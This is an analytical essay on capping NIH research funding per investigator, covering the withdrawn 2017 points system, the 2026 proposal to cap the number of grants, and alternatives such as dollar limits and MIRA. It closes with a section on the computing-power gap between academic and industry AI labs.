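The NIH expected the cap to affect about 6% of its investigators. Wahls calls the plan modest because only about one in five investigators with more than $1 million a year in project grants held more than three such grants. This comparison is slightly off, since a PI could exceed the 21-point cap with only three grants. For example, a large centre grant (11 points), an R01 (7) and an R21 (5) total 23 points. But Wahls is right that a limit that ignored dollar amounts would not have affected many of the richest labs.

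Collins expected the cap to free money for about 1,600 new awards. By Lauer and Roychowdhury's figures, the top 1% of investigators are some 300 people, so the 6% affected by the cap would be about 1,800. The NIH was therefore assuming that each of them would give up slightly less than one award on average. Wahls points out that 1,600 is few compared with the almost 50,000 competitive grants the NIH supports. Even if the freed money had been producing nothing and the new awards were as productive as the average award, the NIH's total output would have risen by only about 3%.

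A later account puts the number of freed awards at about 900. The NIH probably reached this lower number by changing the index. Collins had said that the figure of 1,600 depended on the policy's details, and by 5 June the agency was exploring a modified GSI, according to Becker Medical Library. If the modified version excluded some kinds of grant, fewer PIs would have exceeded the limit, and they would have had fewer grants to give up. This explanation is inferred from the timing, since the NIH's statements of April and May give only the higher figure.

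### Five weeks of objections

The cap had supporters at first. In 2015, the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which represents more than 30 scientific societies, had recommended a limit on funding per lab. Its deputy executive director, Howard Garrison, called the new policy "a career saver, a life saver" (*NIH Imposes Limitations to Individual Grants*). But Meagher, then president of a society for clinical and translational scientists, recalls in *Remembering the impact of our collective voice* (2017) that concerns grew as people looked at the details. Her society agreed with the aim of helping young researchers but not with the method.

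One objection was that the cap would discourage scientists from working together. Sharing an R01 lowered its score for each PI only from 7 points to 6, so a PI who shared every R01 with a partner would use 18 points on three of them and exceed the limit with a fourth. That PI could hold no more R01s than someone who ran each one alone, and would have half as much money if the partners split it equally. Dividing the 7 points between the partners would have removed the penalty, though two leaders may well spend more time on a project between them than one would.

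Critics also worried about clinical trials, research networks and shared facilities, which serve many labs but need someone to run them. A PI who led a large centre grant would have had 10 points left, enough for one R01 but not two. Training grants, which pay for students in many labs, raise a similar problem. If leading one used up points, senior scientists would have a reason to leave the job to someone else. These objections are strong, but they concern how particular grants are scored, and the NIH could have met most of them by exempting grants that serve other people's labs.

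Zimmer reports in *NIH Revises Funding Strategy for Young Researchers* that senior scientists also said the cap would hold back especially productive labs. The comparison with Tom Brady rests on this argument, but it works less well for a fourth grant than for a first. The cap would have left every star scientist with three R01s, and paying a star quarterback twice as much doesn't double what he contributes. Lauer's team had also found diminishing returns among elite investigators. The objection still has some force for a PI whose fourth project is better than any newcomer's, and the plan made no exception for such people.

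### The criticism of the NIH's analysis

Janssens, Miller and Narayan (2017), in *The data and analysis underlying NIH’s decision to cap research support*, criticised the basis of the policy after the NIH had withdrawn it. They questioned the quality of the data and whether the GSI and the annual weighted Relative Citation Ratio (RCR), the sum of a PI's citation scores per year, were valid measures. They also said the NIH should have confirmed the 21-point limit with new data.

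The complaint about the GSI is a fair criticism of the limit. Lauer and colleagues fixed the points before they looked at any outcomes, but that doesn't show an R21 takes five-sevenths as much of a PI's attention as an R01. The finding of diminishing returns is less open to the complaint, because it also appeared when Lauer's team measured support in dollars.

Their use of the RCR is harder to defend. The median and the highest RCR, which they also tried, are not totals, so they can't confirm that total output grows more slowly than funding. Studies that counted papers instead, including the Canadian one, give better support. Hutchins and colleagues, who designed the RCR, denied a related charge that it had become central to how the NIH manages grants, and said the agency considers many other things, such as public health needs. That may be true of decisions about individual grants, but the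 RCR was central to the cap if Janssens and her co-authors are right about how the NIH chose the 21-point limit.

The most serious problem with the data is selection, because the NIH chose who received the funding. Lauer's separate curves for different groups could only partly correct for this. New data of the same kind would not help much, because the NIH would have chosen those recipients too. To address the problem, a re-analysis would have had to follow the same PIs as their funding changed.

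The commentary also criticizes the NIH in its title for a lack of transparency, and the dates support this. The 1,600 estimate already appears in *IC Directors' Meeting Highlights* (2017), the notes of a 27 April meeting where the heads of the NIH's institutes mainly discussed how to carry out the policy. Collins's announcement cited a blog post by Lauer for the agency-wide results. The preprint with the full analysis is dated 29 May, four weeks after the announcement and ten days before the withdrawal.

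Collins also overstated how far the other evidence agreed. He listed *Research groups*, the British study of biology labs, among the analyses showing diminishing returns, although its data fit a straight line. Wahls goes further and says that studies inside and outside the NIH were unanimous.

### The supporters' reply

In *National Institutes of Health introduces cap on number of grants*, published in University Affairs, a stem-cell researcher argued that three R01s are plenty for one lab, and that successful PIs can raise money from charities and other funders. The researcher added that young scientists in big labs often draft grant applications that the head of the lab then signs, and that a cap would give the head a reason to let them apply in their own names.

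The same article says big labs hide their failures. It compares a lab of 35 people that publishes three high-impact papers with a lab of five that publishes one. Seven labs like the second would employ the same 35 people and publish seven such papers. But this assumes every small lab succeeds, and a small lab that publishes nothing important is even easier to overlook than a failed project in a famous lab. The small labs would do better overall if they averaged more than 3/7 of a high-impact paper each, but the article gives no data on whether they do.

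After the withdrawal, Mark Peifer, a cell biologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, started a petition to bring back the GSI. More than 950 researchers signed it, according to The Scientist's *Researchers Petition to Bring Back Grant Caps*. The signers thought the spirit of the policy was good for biomedical research, though critics had called the study behind it flawed. The two views are compatible, because the case for keeping more young scientists employed doesn't depend on the exact shape of Lauer's curve.

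### Why the NIH gave up

Collins announced the withdrawal in NIH's *Launching the Next Generation Researchers Initiative to Strengthen the Biomedical Research Enterprise* (2017). He cited concerns about the GSI's method and its effects on team science, trials, networks, infrastructure and training. According to Kwon's *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized*, Collins told reporters that "we didn't have sufficient confidence in it".

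The objections gave the NIH good reason to doubt its point system and its limit. But they included no evidence that returns to funding are constant or increasing, so the withdrawal is no reason to think the curve of diminishing returns was wrong. According to R&D World, the NIH's 2026 proposal for a cap cites many of the same studies.

Politics probably explains some of the speed. A proposal usually meets more opposition than support when the people who would lose from it know who they are and those who would gain do not, whether or not it would produce more science. The 6% of investigators who stood to lose grants could work out their own scores, and many were senior people whom the NIH was used to hearing from. The scientists who would have won the 1,600 new awards could not know who they were, and the NIH had not settled how it would choose them. The Association of American Medical Colleges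 reported that several institutes were likely to run pilot programmes first.

### The Next Generation Researchers Initiative

The NIH replaced the proposed cap with a fund for younger scientists and set no limit on anyone else. It planned to set aside about $210 million in 2017, rising to about $1.1 billion a year after five years if the money was available. The fund would support early-stage investigators and mid-career investigators, defined as those who had been PIs for ten years or less and were either about to lose all their NIH funding or seeking a second grant for excellent work. The NIH aimed to fund most early-career applicants who scored in the top 25%.

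The NIH's wording, $1.1 billion per year, is much more plausible than Kwon's description of the same sum as a five-year total. Kwon describes it as enough for about 2,400 grants, or roughly $460,000 per grant, which is close to the cost of an average project grant for one year. Spread over five years, that would be only about $92,000 a year per grant, far less than an R01.

At full size the initiative would have moved more money than the cap, since 1,600 awards at $500,000 each come to $800 million a year. But the cap would have taken money mainly from PIs' fourth grants or the equivalent. The initiative's money would have come from the NIH's existing budget, and Kwon reported that it was unclear what the agency would cut. If the NIH paid for a newcomer's first grant by denying an equally good scientist their only grant, output would not rise. Wahls similarly complains that the initiative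 did nothing about inefficient spending in well-funded labs.

In December 2017 the NIH changed its funding policy for the third time that year. It decided to concentrate on researchers struggling to keep their labs open, whatever their age. "Age should not matter," said Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director, as Zimmer reports. Favouring existing labs makes sense if start-up costs are high, because a grant that saves a lab should then produce more than the same grant to an equally good scientist starting from nothing. In a later report, NIH (2018), an advisory group tried to balance the needs of the future workforce against those of existing research programmes.

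Evidence on the results is thin. *Fund behavioral science like the frameworks we endorse* reports that 1,316 early-career researchers were funded under the initiative, but the NIH would have funded some of them anyway. The initiative also can't account for the whole improvement in scientists' chances of funding. A post by Lauer in UNT Health's *NIH Nexus* (2019) shows that a measure of those chances, which counts people instead of applications, began to rise in fiscal year 2015, two years before the initiative existed. To learn whether the policy raised output, the NIH would have to compare the work of the scientists it added with the work the displaced applicants would have done.

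## Choosing what to cap: grants, dollars or effort

In June 2026, nine years after it dropped the points system, the NIH asked for comments on a simpler limit, a cap on the number of Research Project Grants (RPGs) one person can lead or co-lead at once. Every RPG would count as one, whatever its size. The NIH estimated how much money caps of four, three and two would free for other PIs.

| Cap | PIs over the cap in 2025 | Money freed | Share of RPG money | Awards it could support |
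|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grants | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 grants | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 grants | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

R&D World reported that a cap of four could free up to $3.5 billion, but that figure belongs to a cap of two.

Even the correct figure for a cap of four, $1.28 billion, is hard to reproduce. Lauer and Roychowdhury's numbers imply a total of about 30,000 PIs, so the 1.2% with five or more grants would be about 360 people. To free that much money, they would have to give up an average of $3.6 million a year each, though a PI with five grants would need to give up only one. The notice doesn't explain the calculation. The figure would make more sense if PIs gave up their largest grants, but they would presumably keep those and give up the smallest.

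### Two ways to phase in the cap

Under the NIH's main proposal, PIs over the cap could keep their current grants until they renewed one or won a new one. For each renewal, the PI's institution would have to give up one of the PI's other grants, either by ending it early or by asking the NIH to put another researcher in charge.

One of the notice's examples assumes a cap of two grants. Researcher X runs three R01s alone and shares a U01, another type of project grant. When X renews one R01, the university transfers another to Researcher Y, an assistant professor in a different department who does similar work. The next year X renews the U01, and four months later the university ends the last unrenewed R01, leaving X with two grants.

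X gave up two grants in this example, but only one freed any money, because the R01 that went to Y costs the NIH as much as before. The table's figures are therefore closer to upper limits, unless universities rarely transfer grants.

The proposal is also harder on new projects than on old ones. If X had won a new R01 while holding all four grants, the university would have had to give up three of them at once, compared with one for a renewal. A PI over the cap would therefore have a reason to prolong old work, even though the policy is meant to produce more innovation.

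The alternative is to bring every PI down to the cap within a year of the policy's start. That would free money sooner, but the NIH says it could be abrupt. In its comments, FASEB (2026), the federation of biological societies that welcomed the 2017 cap, preferred the gradual route because long studies of patients can't simply be paused. It also asked for waivers when a small institution has nobody qualified to take over a grant.

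### The responses

The NIH received nearly 3,300 responses. About 40% opposed the proposal, 32% had mixed views and 27% supported it. Half of the opponents wanted no cap, and a third named a cap of four. When the three groups are weighted by size, roughly two-thirds of all respondents named some cap, and four was the most common choice. Respondents chose to write in, so their views are weak evidence of what most scientists want.

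About 750 respondents asked the NIH to consider capping dollars instead of grants. Around 700 wanted shared grants to count only partially toward the cap, and about 400 suggested that PIs commit a minimum share of their time to each grant.

FASEB supported a cap of three, partly because it would free most of the available money with much less disruption than a cap of two. On the NIH's figures, a cap of three would free 58% as much money as a cap of two while affecting a third as many PIs. But the same reasoning favours a cap of four even more, since that would free 36% as much while affecting a ninth as many. A funder who cares mainly about output should instead ask who would make better use of a PI's third grant. On the elasticities given earlier, and ignoring start-up costs, a newcomer half as productive as the PI would produce more with that grant than the PI would.

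The NIH promised more information after reviewing the comments, but it had announced no decision by early October.

### Four labs under four limits

The four PIs in this example are invented. P has one programme grant of $1.5 million a year and spends 40% of her time on it. Q has four small grants worth $600,000 in total, and R has a half share in four R01s, which also gives him $600,000. Both spend 15% of their time on each grant. S is the sole PI on three R01s worth $900,000 in total, and she spends 20% of her time on each because she also teaches and treats patients.

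| PI | Cap of three, every grant counts as one | Cap of three, shared grants count in part | Cap of $800,000 a year | At least 25% of the PI's time per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, one large grant | Within | Within | Over | Within |
| Q, four small grants | Over | Over | Within | Over |
| R, four shared grants | Over | Within | Within | Over |
| S, three ordinary grants | Within | Within | Over | Over |

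A cap on the number of grants and a cap on dollars can give opposite answers about whom to limit. A cap on the number of grants restricts investigators with many small or shared grants, but leaves many of the richest labs unaffected. Wahls estimates that even a cap of two grants would leave about half of the investigators who receive more than $1 million a year unaffected.

PIs could get around a cap on the number of grants by merging several projects into one large application. They could also move work into centre grants such as the P50 and U54, which aren't on the NIH's list of RPGs, or let a junior colleague lead a grant in name only. FASEB wants the NIH to require proof that any replacement PI is independent. Exempting small grants, as about 670 respondents suggested, would help Q but give everyone a reason to split projects into grants small enough to be exempt.

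Since September 2025 the NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one PI, according to WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations*. This cap does little to limit how many grants a PI can hold. At a success rate of 20%, six applications a year yield 1.2 grants a year, and since grants last four or five years, the PI could still hold about five at once.

### Wahls's dollar limits

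Wahls proposed that every funded investigator should receive between $200,000 and $800,000 a year in total costs. His calculation uses NIH data for 2015:

1. Some 5,038 investigators, a fifth of the total, each received more than $800,000, for a combined $8.39 billion. Limiting them to $800,000 would free $4.36 billion.
2. Another 2,302 received between $10,000 and $199,999. Raising them to $200,000 would cost $0.14 billion.
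3. The remaining $4.22 billion would pay for 10,542 new investigators at $400,000 each.

The arithmetic is right, but Wahls assumes that the newcomers would be as productive as the investigators who lost funding. Those over the limit had an average of $1.67 million each, so the limit would cut their funding by about half. The table shows how much output they would lose, and how productive the newcomers would have to be, at the same level of funding, to make up for it.

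| Assumption about returns | Output lost by the labs that are cut | Break-even productivity of newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.33 | 21% | 16% |
| Elasticity of 0.6 | 36% | 40% |
| Elasticity of 0.6, with a $100,000 start-up cost | 38% | 49% |
| Output proportional to funding | 52% | About 100% |

If returns diminish at anything like these rates, Wahls's plan only needs newcomers to be half as good as current grantees. It is unclear whether they would be, because funding 10,500 of them would mean going well beyond the near misses. About 90,000 people applied over five years and 27,500 won a grant, so his plan would raise the share funded from 31% to 42%.

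A more serious problem is that some large budgets support several labs. If a $1.6 million programme pays for four labs with $400,000 each, cutting it to $800,000 would close two working labs to fund two new ones, and the newcomers would have to be as good as the people they replaced. Wahls wants few or no exceptions, so his rule would apply to such programmes too.

His limits would also restrict scientists whose research is expensive the most. He replies that the fourfold range leaves room for differences in cost, which is true for most lab work but not for a large clinical trial. Because he counts total costs, a PI's research budget would also depend on the university's overhead rate. Under the $800,000 limit, a PI would have $533,000 to spend on research with a 50% overhead rate, but only $471,000 with a 70% rate. A limit on direct costs would avoid this.

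A PI could evade a dollar cap by listing a colleague as the leader of a project the PI actually runs. The PI could also share a grant with colleagues but control all the money, if the NIH counted an equal share toward each person's cap.

### Effort and shared grants

If the problem is that PIs run out of time, the most direct remedy is to require a minimum share of their time for each grant. A minimum of 25% would limit anyone to four grants, and would limit a surgeon who spends half the week operating to two. It would not affect a PI with one enormous grant. Because PIs report their own time, it would also be hard to catch one who promises 25% and gives 10%.

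Partial credit for shared grants helps people like R, whom a simple count treats as having four full grants. The simplest formula counts 1/N of a grant for each of N leaders, but this rewards adding names. A PI who runs an R01 alone could add three nominal partners and cut its weight from 1 to 0.25. FASEB rejects both this formula and the simple count, and wants shares based on actual budgets, effort or roles. Weighting by budget would largely remove the incentive, but it would also make the rule more like a dollar cap.

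### Extra review instead of a limit

A funder can also require extra review for well-funded labs without setting a fixed limit. According to NIH's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA)*, the NIGMS advisory council gives applications for that award a special review if the PI has more than $1.5 million a year in total costs from all sources. Money from charities and other parts of the NIH counts toward that threshold, though the institute depends on the PI to report it.

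The NIH's Unified Funding Strategy, announced in November 2025, applies a looser version to the whole agency. Institutes must consider how much NIH money an investigator already has when they make new awards, according to The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026).

Review leaves room for exceptions. Donna Ginther gave R&D World the example of a leading Alzheimer's researcher who has a great new idea but is already at the cap. A council could approve a grant for that idea, while a fixed cap would force the researcher to give up another grant. But a council could also approve almost everything, especially if its members are senior scientists who run large labs themselves. A funder that relies on review should publish how often it rejects applications reviewed this way.

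In the strategy's first year, the NIH funded 1,648 early-stage investigators, a record and 25% above the ten-year average (NIH, 2026). So the agency can support more newcomers without a cap. But as part of the strategy, the NIH also told institutes to sustain early-career scientists, so the increase doesn't show that they turned down well-funded labs to fund newcomers.

### One flexible award per investigator

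MIRA, the NIGMS award that replaces a PI's separate grants with one, now makes up over 60% of the institute's R01-type awards. It lets PIs change direction without asking permission, and NIGMS renews it much more often than R01s. In return, PIs must give up nearly all other NIGMS research money, including subcontracts on colleagues' grants. Established PIs can request up to $750,000 a year in direct costs, and new investigators usually get $275,000.

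The 12% budget cut mentioned earlier generally applies to PIs with more than $400,000 from NIGMS. Someone with $500,000 would lose $60,000, so the institute needs nearly five such cuts to pay for one new investigator. This saves much less than Wahls's plan would, but PIs accept it voluntarily in exchange for stability and less paperwork. A funder may save more with a 12% cut that PIs accept than with a 50% cut it has to withdraw.

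MIRA leaves a gap because it replaces only NIGMS grants. A PI can still get an R01 from the cancer institute, and so has a reason to describe new work as cancer research. The NIH plans to extend the model. Its *Investigator-Focused Award (Parent R35)* (2026) forecasts an award that would normally be a PI's main or only grant from the awarding institute, with the first awards due in July 2028. The same gap would remain unless institutes limited a PI to one such award across the agency. Under the proposed cap, a $750,000 award of this kind would also count the same as a small two-year R03.

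### Lifetime limits

The Good Science Project tentatively suggests limiting how many grants, or how much money, a person can receive as PI over a career. Scientists who reached the limit could still work on grants and draw salary from them, but someone else would have to lead. This would move leadership to younger people, because scientists who won their first grant long ago tend to have won more in total.

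A lifetime limit on grants would do much less about diminishing returns. A limit of ten five-year grants would allow a PI to hold two at a time for 25 years, or five at a time for ten years. A PI with five at a time might be badly overstretched and still be within the rules. The limit would also stop scientists whose best ideas come late from leading the work on them. As with a simple count of grants, the easiest way to evade it is to name a junior scientist as PI while the senior scientist stays in charge. A gentler version would give a renewal priority if the senior scientist hands over leadership to a first-time PI.

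The Good Science Project also proposes capping grants for a single line of research. Software would compare each application with earlier grants and papers and flag those that differ little from them. The cap would not affect a PI with five unrelated projects, even if five is more than one person can supervise. Applicants would also learn to reword their proposals so that similar work looked new.

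### Paying for grants in full at the start

While the NIH considers a cap that would create more awards, it is also paying for more grants up front, which reduces the number of new ones for several years. Suppose it can afford 100 grant-years of research annually and every grant lasts four years. If it pays year by year, it starts 25 new grants a year and spends the rest on existing ones. If it switches to paying for all new grants in full at the start, it still owes 75 grant-years to existing projects in the first year, so the other 25 pay for only about six new grants. It can start about 12 in the second year, 19 in the third and 25 again in the fourth.

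If only half the money for new awards goes to four-year grants paid up front, the same calculation gives a 38% drop in the number of new awards in the first year. This matches Berg's estimate in R&D World's *What the NIH’s new funding model means for your lab* that the number would fall from about 10,000 to 6,200.

The NIH has not gone that far, partly because Congress held up-front funding in fiscal year 2026 to the previous year's level. Berg estimated in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that even this level would reduce the number of new and renewed grants in 2026 by about 970. The 1,900 awards from a cap of four are the total it could support at any one time, which works out to about 475 new awards a year if each lasts four years. A cap of three would add about 755 a year. Only a cap of two, which would add about 1,300, would more than make up for the loss.

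The results for 2026 were better than these estimates might suggest. According to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), new and renewed awards of all kinds fell by 19% in 2025 but recovered in 2026 to within 2% of their 2024 level. About 22% of the new and renewed RPGs in 2026 were paid up front, compared with 10% in 2024. Over half of those paid up front in 2026 were R21s, which last two years, so each displaces only one other grant. The NIH also had fewer existing grants to pay for in 2026 because it had paid some off in 2025.

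Paying for grants up front makes either kind of cap harder to run. A dollar cap would have to count each payment as spread over the life of the grant, or a PI with a single R01 could exceed the limit in the grant's first year. Under a cap on the number of grants, ending a grant that the NIH has already paid for frees none of the current year's budget for a newcomer.

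## Allowing for computing power: academic and industrial AI labs

The NIH's cap proposals rest on studies of labs that spend most of their money on people, whom the PI has to supervise. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) also needs compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. An extra GPU takes little of a PI's time, so Alberts's explanation for diminishing returns hardly applies to it.

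Computing also has thresholds. A biologist who can afford only half the mice can usually run a smaller experiment, but a group whose machines have only half the memory a model needs may not be able to run the model at all. In that case, the money spent on those machines contributes nothing to that experiment.

### What a threshold does to the best grant

In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.6, the most efficient grant was 2.5 times a lab's start-up cost. Suppose an AI lab has the same $100,000 start-up cost but also needs a computing cluster that costs $1 million a year. If the lab pays for the whole cluster itself, its start-up cost is $1.1 million and its most efficient grant is $2.75 million. If 20 labs split the cost equally, each has a start-up cost of $150,000, and the most efficient grant falls to $375,000. The need for expensive computing is therefore a reason to concentrate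 money on shared clusters, but not necessarily on a few PIs. Labs can't share a cluster this way when one project needs all of it for months.

The best evidence that a computing threshold can hold back research comes from the first university computers. In a draft paper, *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced their arrival at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. An early commercial model, the UNIVAC I, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in today's money. Similar universities often got their machines years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago got one only in 1958, as a donation from the manufacturer.

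Aldighieri and Malpassi compared subjects that had relied on manual calculation before 1945 with other subjects at the same university, then compared that gap with the one at universities that didn't yet have a computer. This method removes any growth that affected all of a university's subjects equally. Within ten years of a computer's arrival, output in the calculation-heavy physical sciences had risen by about 15% relative to the others, and citations per paper by about 22%. Some ideas were decades older than the computers needed to carry them out. A scientist set out how to forecast the weather by calculation in 1922, but nobody could do it on a digital computer until 1950.

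This design provides fairly good evidence of causation, though a university might have bought a computer because its physicists were already doing well. It provides little evidence about diminishing returns, because it compares having a computer with having none. It also can't show whether spending $1.5 million on scientists instead would have produced more.

The value of a supercomputer depends on the field. Apon and Ngo (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science or economics. Their data predate large AI models, so the result for computer science may no longer hold. A University of Arkansas news release, *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*, describes the returns to such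 investment as "strong, but quickly depreciating". Unlike diminishing returns, depreciating returns fade as the machine ages, so a university has to keep buying, and a funder should treat a cluster as a running cost.

### What universities and companies have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. Respondents typically had one to eight GPUs for a few days at a time, or a few weeks at best. Most (85%) had no budget for renting computers online, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The survey circulated by word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat channels, so it may have attracted people with complaints.

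More recent figures are similar. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) draws on hardware details in papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Among 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more. The median set-up could do 1,248 trillion calculations a second, about as many as four of Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPUs. That was nearly 14 times the 2020 figure, mainly because chips were newer and more researchers used three to eight GPUs. Some of these papers came from companies, so the typical university group probably had less computing power.

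At the other extreme, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus cluster had about 200,000 GPUs in March 2025, 50,000 times as many as a group with four. Companies have kept building clusters since.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academic hardware would take to train several models. They timed a few training steps and calculated the length of the full run with the best settings they could find. The table gives their results, in days, for three versions of a language model called Pythia. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The RTX 3090 is a desktop GPU that costs about $1,300, and the H100 is the successor to the A100.

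| Parameters | Two RTX 3090s | One A100 | Two A100s | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 109 | 72 | 36 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 1,040 | 342 | 148 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 7,157 | Impossible | 488 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

For the smallest of these models, doubling the number of A100s halves the training time, so returns to hardware are constant. The largest model can't be trained on one A100. Going from two to four cuts its training time by 65%, because less time is lost to working around limited GPU memory. Returns to hardware therefore increase just above the minimum needed to train the model, whereas the biomedical curve would lead a funder to expect diminishing returns.

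Better software can lower the threshold. With default settings, training was impossible for 9 of 20 combinations of Pythia model and GPU, even with more than one GPU, but all 20 worked with the best settings. Time can also substitute for money. A $130,000 machine with four H100s can train the one-billion-parameter model in 8 days, while a $4,000 machine with two RTX 3090s takes over 100 days.

Neither remedy helps very much. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A model with ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia in the table, trained on ten times as much text, needs about 100 times as much compute. Eight A100s would take 21 years to train it, even if they had enough memory. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could in principle do it in about three hours. Renting A100s for the run would cost around $2.7 million at the long-term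 price that Khandelwal and colleagues quote, which works out at about $1.85 an hour for each A100. Companies' leading models cost far more. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) report in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that the cost of training widely used models had already passed tens of millions of dollars by early 2024.

Running a finished model costs much less than training one, but it also requires a minimum amount of hardware. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to load. That requires two A100s, which together cost about $38,000. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 25, or $475,000. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts the memory needed by about three-quarters, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

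The typical gap in computing power between academic and company researchers is much smaller than the gap between a university machine and Colossus. Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry teams at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams' hardware in 2021. Only about 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best academic team. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report that a 2022 survey of American AI researchers found no significant difference between academics and company researchers in the GPU-hours used on their most demanding project, though the academics may have used slower chips.

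### Who works on large models

Besiroglu and colleagues also examined 650 notable AI models, and called a model large-scale if its compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams of only company researchers produced 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

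These figures show who builds large models, but they are weak evidence of how a lack of compute affects academic research. Since the study defines large-scale models by how much compute they used, the organisations with the most compute were bound to make most of them. The academic share can also fall because companies build more models, even if universities build as many as before. The study does find that academic-only teams wrote a smaller share of papers in subfields whose abstracts used more computing terms. This is a correlation, and companies may prefer those subfields because they are closer to products.

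Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to measure the causal effect of computing power on who publishes AI research. In 2012 a program trained on GPUs won a well-known image-recognition contest, which suddenly made computing power much more valuable in AI research. Ahmed and Wahed used 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without this shock, based on trends at conferences in other areas of computer science. The table shows the difference between actual and expected output.

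| Institutions | Papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The design supports the claim that the rise of the new methods helped rich institutions and hurt poorer ones. It is weaker evidence that compute was the reason, since the same institutions could also hire the scarce experts, and the companies among them had better data. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the divergence to compute because large companies wrote more about compute-heavy methods, but the companies would also have done so if the experts had mattered most. The estimates may also be too large if companies moved researchers from other areas into AI, because that would raise their AI output and lower the output used for comparison.

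Neither study measures returns to compute. They show which institutions published, without linking each lab's output to the amount of compute it had.

### Whether more compute brings more citations

Chen and colleagues come closest to a returns curve. For each paper that reported its hardware, they multiplied the number of GPUs by each GPU's top speed. Between 2020 and 2023, the top 20% of papers by this measure had 84% to 90% of the computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. The other 80% therefore got at least 11 times as many citations per unit of computing power.

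After controlling for topic, year, conference, and the number of authors and institutions, Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power was associated with 61% more citations. That is an elasticity of about 0.21, which suggests steeply diminishing returns. In a second model, which gives less weight to the most-cited papers, the increase was only 19%, an elasticity of about 0.07. Compute might help the most successful papers more than typical ones, which would explain the difference.

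Both elasticities describe the compute behind a single paper, so they can't be compared directly with the NIH figures for a whole lab. A group with ten times the GPUs could put them all into one paper and expect 61% more citations, or, if it had enough people and ideas, write ten papers and expect ten times as many citations. A low return on compute alone also doesn't imply an equally low return on larger grants, because a larger grant would normally pay for both people and machines. If staff had an elasticity of 0.5 and compute one of 0.2, for example, doubling both would raise output by 62%, a combined elasticity of 0.7.

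The estimates are also correlations, and well-equipped authors may get more citations because they are better known, which would make compute look more useful than it is. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the authors' and institutions' past records, a related estimate fell by about an eighth. They measured hardware but not how long it ran, so a cluster used for an hour counts as much as one used for a month, and this kind of error tends to push the estimate towards zero. Most papers in the sample used at most eight GPUs, so the results provide little evidence about returns at the scale of the largest companies.

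*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,889 papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The papers are about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that researchers adapt to many tasks. The median paper used four GPUs. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while total computing power correlated more strongly. These correlations don't measure how much citations rise with each increase in computing resources, so they can't show whether returns diminish.

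Only about 17% of the papers reported the number of GPUs used, so Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 lead authors. In 46% of the papers with both a published and a survey figure, the authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out of the paper. Published figures therefore understate how many GPUs a successful project needs.

Hao and colleagues also report that more GPUs were associated with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences. But only one of the eight publishes the papers it rejects. At that conference, rejected papers used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the distributions of compute were very similar. A lack of GPUs is unlikely to be the usual reason for rejection, though it may stop researchers from writing a paper.

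### What a group can do without a giant cluster

Before paying for hardware, a funder should ask what kind of access to computing power a project needs. The options below are listed roughly from most to least expensive.

| Kind of research | What the group needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading-scale model from scratch | Thousands of GPUs and engineers to run them | Far beyond an ordinary grant |
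| Retraining or examining an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download | Enough GPUs to load it, and more to retrain it | Companies decide which models to release |
| Training small models from scratch | One to eight GPUs for days or weeks | Results may not hold for larger models |
| Testing a company's model through its online service | Money for queries | The model's inner workings stay hidden, and the company can change it |

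Most published work falls outside the top row. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 13% of papers concerned the initial training of a model, 36% adapted a model after training, and 49% studied or improved how models perform in use. Researchers most often used Llama, a model family whose parameters Meta has released. People who can't afford large-scale training don't publish papers about it, so these percentages don't measure how useful it would be to academics.

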